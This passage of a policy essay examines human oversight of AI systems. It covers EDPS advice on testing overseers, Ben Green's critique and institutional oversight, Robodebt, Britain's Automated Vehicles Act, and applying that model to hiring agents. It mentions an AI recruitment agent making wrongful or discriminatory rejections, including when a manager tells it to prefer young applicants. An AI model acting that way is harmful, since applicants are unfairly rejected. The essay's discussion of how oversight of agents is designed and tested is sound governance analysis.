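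The EDPS cites an experiment that is more worrying for the hotel chain, in which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter with plenty of time and a working override button might therefore still approve discriminatory rejections if she thinks her employer wants them.

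The EDPS recommends several ways to check whether oversight works. The recruiter could record her own judgment of an application before seeing the agent's. A second person could assess some of the same applications independently. Airport security software tests screeners' attention by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, then immediately shows the screeners whether they spotted them. A hotel chain could test its recruiter in the same way with invented applicants whom the agent had wrongly rejected, provided that it used the results to improve the job as well as to grade the recruiter.

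When oversight fails, the EDPS wants the organization to investigate the whole arrangement before blaming the person overseeing the system. In the recruiter's case, the organization would ask why she had 900 rejections to review in a day.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better working conditions are enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make it seem acceptable for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Vendors and agencies can then shift the blame for harm onto the official who was supposed to prevent it.

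Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without a proper check because management rewarded volume. Requiring human review did not fix the bad method, and it made the scheme look safer than it was.

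Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that the law can keep human overseers without treating them as reliable. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux called *institutionalized distrust*, which assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or too close to the organization they are checking. Organizations would have to justify their systems in detailed reports, rotate people out of oversight roles, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well their oversight works. People affected by a decision could challenge it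 in court. Laux's proposal has a lot in common with Green's plan but focuses more on what happens after an organization adopts the system.

Green identified a weakness in laws that restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine: an agency can escape them by adding an official who approves everything. The AI Act avoids this weakness. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the hotel chain's agent remains subject to the high-risk rules even if the chain adds a recruiter. The Act also requires risk management, accuracy and logging, and treats human oversight as especially important for the risks that remain.

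Still, the Act does not expressly require providers to test whether real overseers catch errors. Green is right that providers should have to. A provider of recruitment software could plant wrongful rejections for overseers to catch, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands for its testers, and publish the results before selling the product.

Green's second stage is harder to apply outside government. Voters have a claim to decide how their welfare agency treats people, but it is less clear who would vote on a hotel chain's hiring software. Prior approval also becomes outdated if the agent changes. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the fundamental rights assessments the Act requires from public bodies and some companies may not keep up with an agent that regularly changes its behavior. Institutional review would therefore have to continue for as long as the agent is in use.

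### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that depends on the driver's attention, like the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, does not qualify, and its driver remains responsible.

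| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| A person is driving | The driver |
| The vehicle is driving itself, with a person in the driver's seat who could take over | The authorized company |
| That person has taken control, or the time for taking over has run out | That person |
| The vehicle is driving itself and nobody on board is expected to take over | The authorized company, with a licensed operator responsible for handling problems during the trip |

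The authorized company, which the Act calls an *authorised self-driving entity*, will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must keep the vehicle up to the legal standard while the authorization lasts. Regulators can order it to correct problems, fine it or withdraw the authorization. It commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. A robotaxi operator needs a separate license, and a company like Waymo could hold both roles.

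The person who could take over is the *user-in-charge*. While the vehicle drives itself, they are immune from prosecution for how it drives, but are still responsible for matters such as insurance. They must also be fit to drive, because the vehicle may prompt them to take control. The Act calls this prompt a *transition demand*. It must be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, and the vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime.

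Suppose, for illustration, that a car gives its user 10 seconds to take over before roadworks. If the car runs a red light after 5 seconds, while the user is still putting away a laptop, the user is immune and the company is responsible. If the user takes the wheel after 7 seconds, they are responsible from then on. If they do nothing, their immunity ends after 10 seconds, but the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

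A clear time limit is much better than expecting a person to watch the road for hours and react instantly. It works only if it gives a driver who has been reading enough time to understand the traffic. If regulators approve too short a period, the user could become a moral crumple zone when it ends, taking the blame for a crash they had too little time to prevent.

The immunity covers criminal law. An earlier law from 2018 lets an injured person claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove which piece of software failed before they are paid.

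Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow small pilots of taxi and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026.

### Could the British model work for software agents?

A regulator might authorize a hotel chain's AI agent to acknowledge applications, answer questions from an approved job description and book interviews without anyone watching. The provider would be liable for mistakes in those tasks, and the recruiter would be immune. The chain and its human decision-makers would remain responsible for rejections.

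If an applicant asked something outside the approved material, the agent would send the recruiter a handover request and tell the applicant that a person would reply. This agent can wait much more easily than a car at 60 mph, because it can leave an email unsent, so the recruiter could have until the next morning to respond.

The model fits less well when the user's instructions shape the agent's conduct. A passenger's choice of destination hardly affects how carefully a car drives, but a manager who tells a recruitment agent to prefer "young and energetic" applicants causes it to discriminate. Immunity should not cover such an instruction, but the instruction's effect may be hard to separate from that of a fault in the agent. Users with immunity would also have less reason to limit what an agent can access, so the authorization would have to set those limits.

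Most office work also has no common standard. The British Act can compare a vehicle with a careful and competent human driver because drivers share the same roads and rules. Recruiters disagree about what makes a good applicant, so a regulator could more easily authorize an agent to book interviews than to choose whom to interview.

According to The Business Times, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, urges financial institutions to match their controls to the risk, and another of its documents covers how an agent's actions can be authorized, recorded and escalated to a person. Matching controls to risk suits agents well because a single agent can perform both harmless and dangerous actions. But as described there, the regulator asks the institutions that use AI to apply the controls, so its guidance does not transfer responsibility to the developer as the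 British Act does.

A rule like Britain's would be most useful for products such as Claude Code, whose default settings let people stop watching but whose terms leave them responsible. Before telling users they no longer needed to approve an action, a company would have to show that the agent could perform it safely unwatched. The company would then be responsible for the result.
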